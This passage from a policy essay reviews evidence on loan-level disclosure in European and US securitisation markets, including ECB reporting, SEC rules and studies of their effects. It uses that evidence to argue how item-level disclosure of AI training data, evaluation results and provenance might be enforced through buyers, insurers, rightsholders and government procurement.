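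Before the sale, an investor downloads the file and uses details such as credit score and loan size to estimate each loan's chance of default. The investor can then add up the expected losses to see how much protection a tranche needs and decide whether the yield is high enough. The later reports show whether the estimates were right.

Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) found in *Auto ABS Loan-Level Data* that loan-level data substantially improved forecasts of car-loan defaults. Neilson and colleagues estimate from download records that between 52% and 85% of prospective investors in car-loan bonds obtained the loan-level files before the sale.

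### Better loans in Europe

The best evidence that item-level disclosure can change behaviour comes from the European Central Bank (ECB). Since January 2013, banks that borrow from the ECB against bonds backed by their own loans have had to report on every loan each quarter. A bank that doesn't report can't use this very cheap funding.

*Enhancing Loan Quality through Transparency* (Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2017) examined 974,717 loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 37 banks in seven countries. It compared loans that a bank made after it began reporting with earlier loans in the same pool, adjusting for differences such as the interest rate and the borrower's industry. The newer loans were 2.01 percentage points less likely to be in default, a reduction of more than a quarter relative to the average default rate of 7.00%. The expected loss after a default was 2.40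 percentage points lower, against an average of 29%.

New loans have had less time to go wrong, which could explain part of the difference, so the researchers controlled for the time left until each loan was due. They got similar results when they used the loan's age instead. Europe's economy was also changing, but loans from reporting banks did better than loans that other banks made in the same months. The ECB's supervision of its borrowers probably doesn't explain the result either, because it held among banks that had already borrowed from the ECB before 2013.

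Banks might also have put their good loans in the reported pools and kept the bad ones. That should have made the banks themselves riskier, but the cost of insuring against their default fell.

Ertan and colleagues found larger improvements at banks that collected more information about each loan, and at banks whose loans investors could compare with more loans of the same kind from other banks. This suggests disclosure worked partly because outsiders were watching and partly because banks had to learn more about their borrowers. For AI, the second reason supports the case for disclosing provenance, since a developer might make better decisions simply because it has to keep good records.

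Reporting may have affected other lending decisions too. In *Lifting the banking veil*, Kang, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2020) found that a bank's credit terms became more similar across its regions once it had to report.

### Better prices in the United States

Neilson and colleagues studied 586 US securitisations from June 2013 to November 2018. The new rules greatly increased disclosure for the 317 that contained car loans. The other 269 contained debts that the rules didn't cover, mostly credit card balances. They tested how well the bonds' initial yields and credit ratings predicted defaults over the next six months. The table shows the share of the variation in default rates that each predicted, after removing the effects of other features of the bonds.

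| Predictor and type of debt | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yields, car loans | 2% | 19% |
| Yields, other debts | 1% | 3% |
| Ratings, car loans | 3% | 19% |
| Ratings, other debts | 1% | 1% |

The predictive power of yields rose by 17 points for car loans and 2 points for other debts, so the disclosures may account for about 15 points of the increase for car loans. Most of the improvement was in pools with a lot of risk layering or a complicated structure, where averages had hidden the most.

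Rating agencies could already get detailed data from issuers in private, but their ratings became more accurate only when the public could see the data too. Neilson and colleagues think the agencies took more care once investors could check their work. An AI auditor with vetted access might also take more care if outsiders could see at least some of the records behind its conclusions.

But the loans themselves didn't get better. The average default rate for car loans rose from 0.25% to 0.43%, while the rate for other debts rose from 0.21% to 0.26%. The difference in increases wasn't statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other features of the bonds. They also warn that some other shock to car loans could have strengthened the link between yields and defaults.

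Three things could plausibly explain why lenders' behaviour improved in Europe and not in the US. The US car lenders already had detailed data and their own credit scoring models, so they had less to learn from collecting it. They also had no equivalent of the ECB's cheap funding to lose. Finally, six months may be too short to detect better lending.

Klee and Shin (2020), in *Post-crisis Signals in Securitization*, found that even with disclosure, car lenders still knew things about their loans that investors didn't. The lenders signalled the quality of their better loans by holding them longer before selling. Klee and Shin suggest that inattentive investors may be one reason disclosure didn't remove the lenders' advantage.

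### The missing mortgage offerings

Critics of loan-level disclosure point to the US market for registered home-mortgage bonds. In 2004, 52 private issuers sold them, but no private issuer has done so since June 2013. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda says this "strongly suggests that the Commission's current approach does not work", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Seeks Feedback on Expanding Access to RMBS Markets*.

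However, the market had collapsed before the SEC adopted the rules. Sales of registered mortgage bonds by private issuers fell to zero in 2009 and were still only $4 billion in 2013. Government-backed agencies, which are exempt from the rules, issued 92% of single-family mortgage securities in 2024. Private issuers could still have stayed away in anticipation of the rules, since issuers had been commenting on proposals since 2010.

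Car loans are a useful comparison because their issuers had warned that competitors could work out their scoring models from the data, much as xAI now warns about its datasets. In Neilson and colleagues' sample, issuers sold about 5.0 car-loan deals a month before the rules took effect and 4.5 afterwards. Deals backed by other debts fell from 4.2 to 3.9 a month. If the rules reduced the number of car-loan deals, the effect was small.

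Private mortgage issuers have kept selling bonds, but nearly always in private offerings to large institutions, where Schedule AL doesn't apply. Investors in these offerings often receive sensitive details such as five-digit ZIP codes, credit scores and incomes (Mayer Brown, 2025). Someone could identify a borrower in property records by combining the ZIP code with the mortgage's size and date. The SEC (2025) designed some of its public data fields to reduce this risk, so private investors can see more about a borrower than a public filing would show.

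In September 2025 the SEC asked for comments on whether to change its mortgage rules. It suggested removing some fields, letting issuers omit a field if they explain why, and putting sensitive data on websites open only to approved investors. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, strongly supports the review. The American Bankers Association and seven other associations also backed it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations* (2025). SIFMA's Asset Management Group signed their letter, which SIFMA published, so the complaints about the rules don't come only from issuers.

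An earlier letter from four industry associations, sent in 2020, shows what such changes might involve. The associations wanted different loan-level data rather than a return to averages. They asked to remove fields on foreclosures and losses, among others, because issuers often couldn't obtain or verify the information, or because they considered it immaterial. They also wanted to add details about borrowers' credit scores, incomes and jobs.

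The SEC (2025) still described the changes as under consideration when it last reviewed its consultation page, on 31 July 2026. It doesn't appear to have proposed a rule since.

### Who would act on AI records

Item-level records have led LAION to clean its list of images, Epoch AI to correct its mathematics problems, and OpenAI to stop recommending two programming benchmarks. These were changes to datasets and tests, but nobody appears to have measured whether a disclosure law made a frontier developer train its models differently.

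Loan reporting had standard fields, an outcome investors could soon measure, and readers with money at stake. AI records have these features only in part.

| | Training data | Evaluation results | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fields | *MILD* proposes eleven, but no law requires them | A common format exists, but many fields are empty | Two main formats exist, with many optional fields |
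| Measurable outcome | Poor, because disputes about infringement take years | Good for performance on ordinary tasks, poor for rare disasters | Good for a known faulty component, poor for hidden ones |
| Readers with money at stake | Rightsholders | Corporate buyers and insurers | Corporate buyers and insurers |

Corporate buyers probably come closest to the investors' role. A hospital choosing between models could ask for item-level results on radiology questions, test the models on its own cases, and reject any developer whose reported results didn't match its own. It could also demand proof that the training data was licensed if it feared a lawsuit. But buyers care mostly about their own costs and risks, so a hospital has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to someone building a biological weapon.

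Insurers could charge careful developers less, much as investors accept lower yields on safer loans. But insurers have few claims to learn from. At the average default rate in the US study, a pool of 40,000 car loans would have roughly 100 defaults within six months. If an insurer covered 50 AI developers and one in 50 made a claim each year, it would receive one claim a year and need many years to learn which records predict claims. Insurers could learn faster about common problems, such as leaks of customer data, than about disasters.

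Rightsholders have a strong motive to read records of training data, as the settlement with Anthropic shows. A single illustrator has too little at stake to search every developer's records, but a collecting society could do it for thousands of members. But because rightsholders can't take their business elsewhere, they mostly have to sue, which gives developers an incentive to keep worse records. The European Parliament's proposed presumption of use would weaken that incentive.

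The ECB offered banks something they wanted and refused it to any bank that didn't report, which was a simpler method than demanding records and imposing fines. Governments could do the same when they buy AI, by accepting bids only from developers that supply item-level test results and provenance records in a standard format. This would work best on developers that depend on public contracts. A company with enough private customers could turn the contract down, so governments would probably still need the power to fine the largest developers.
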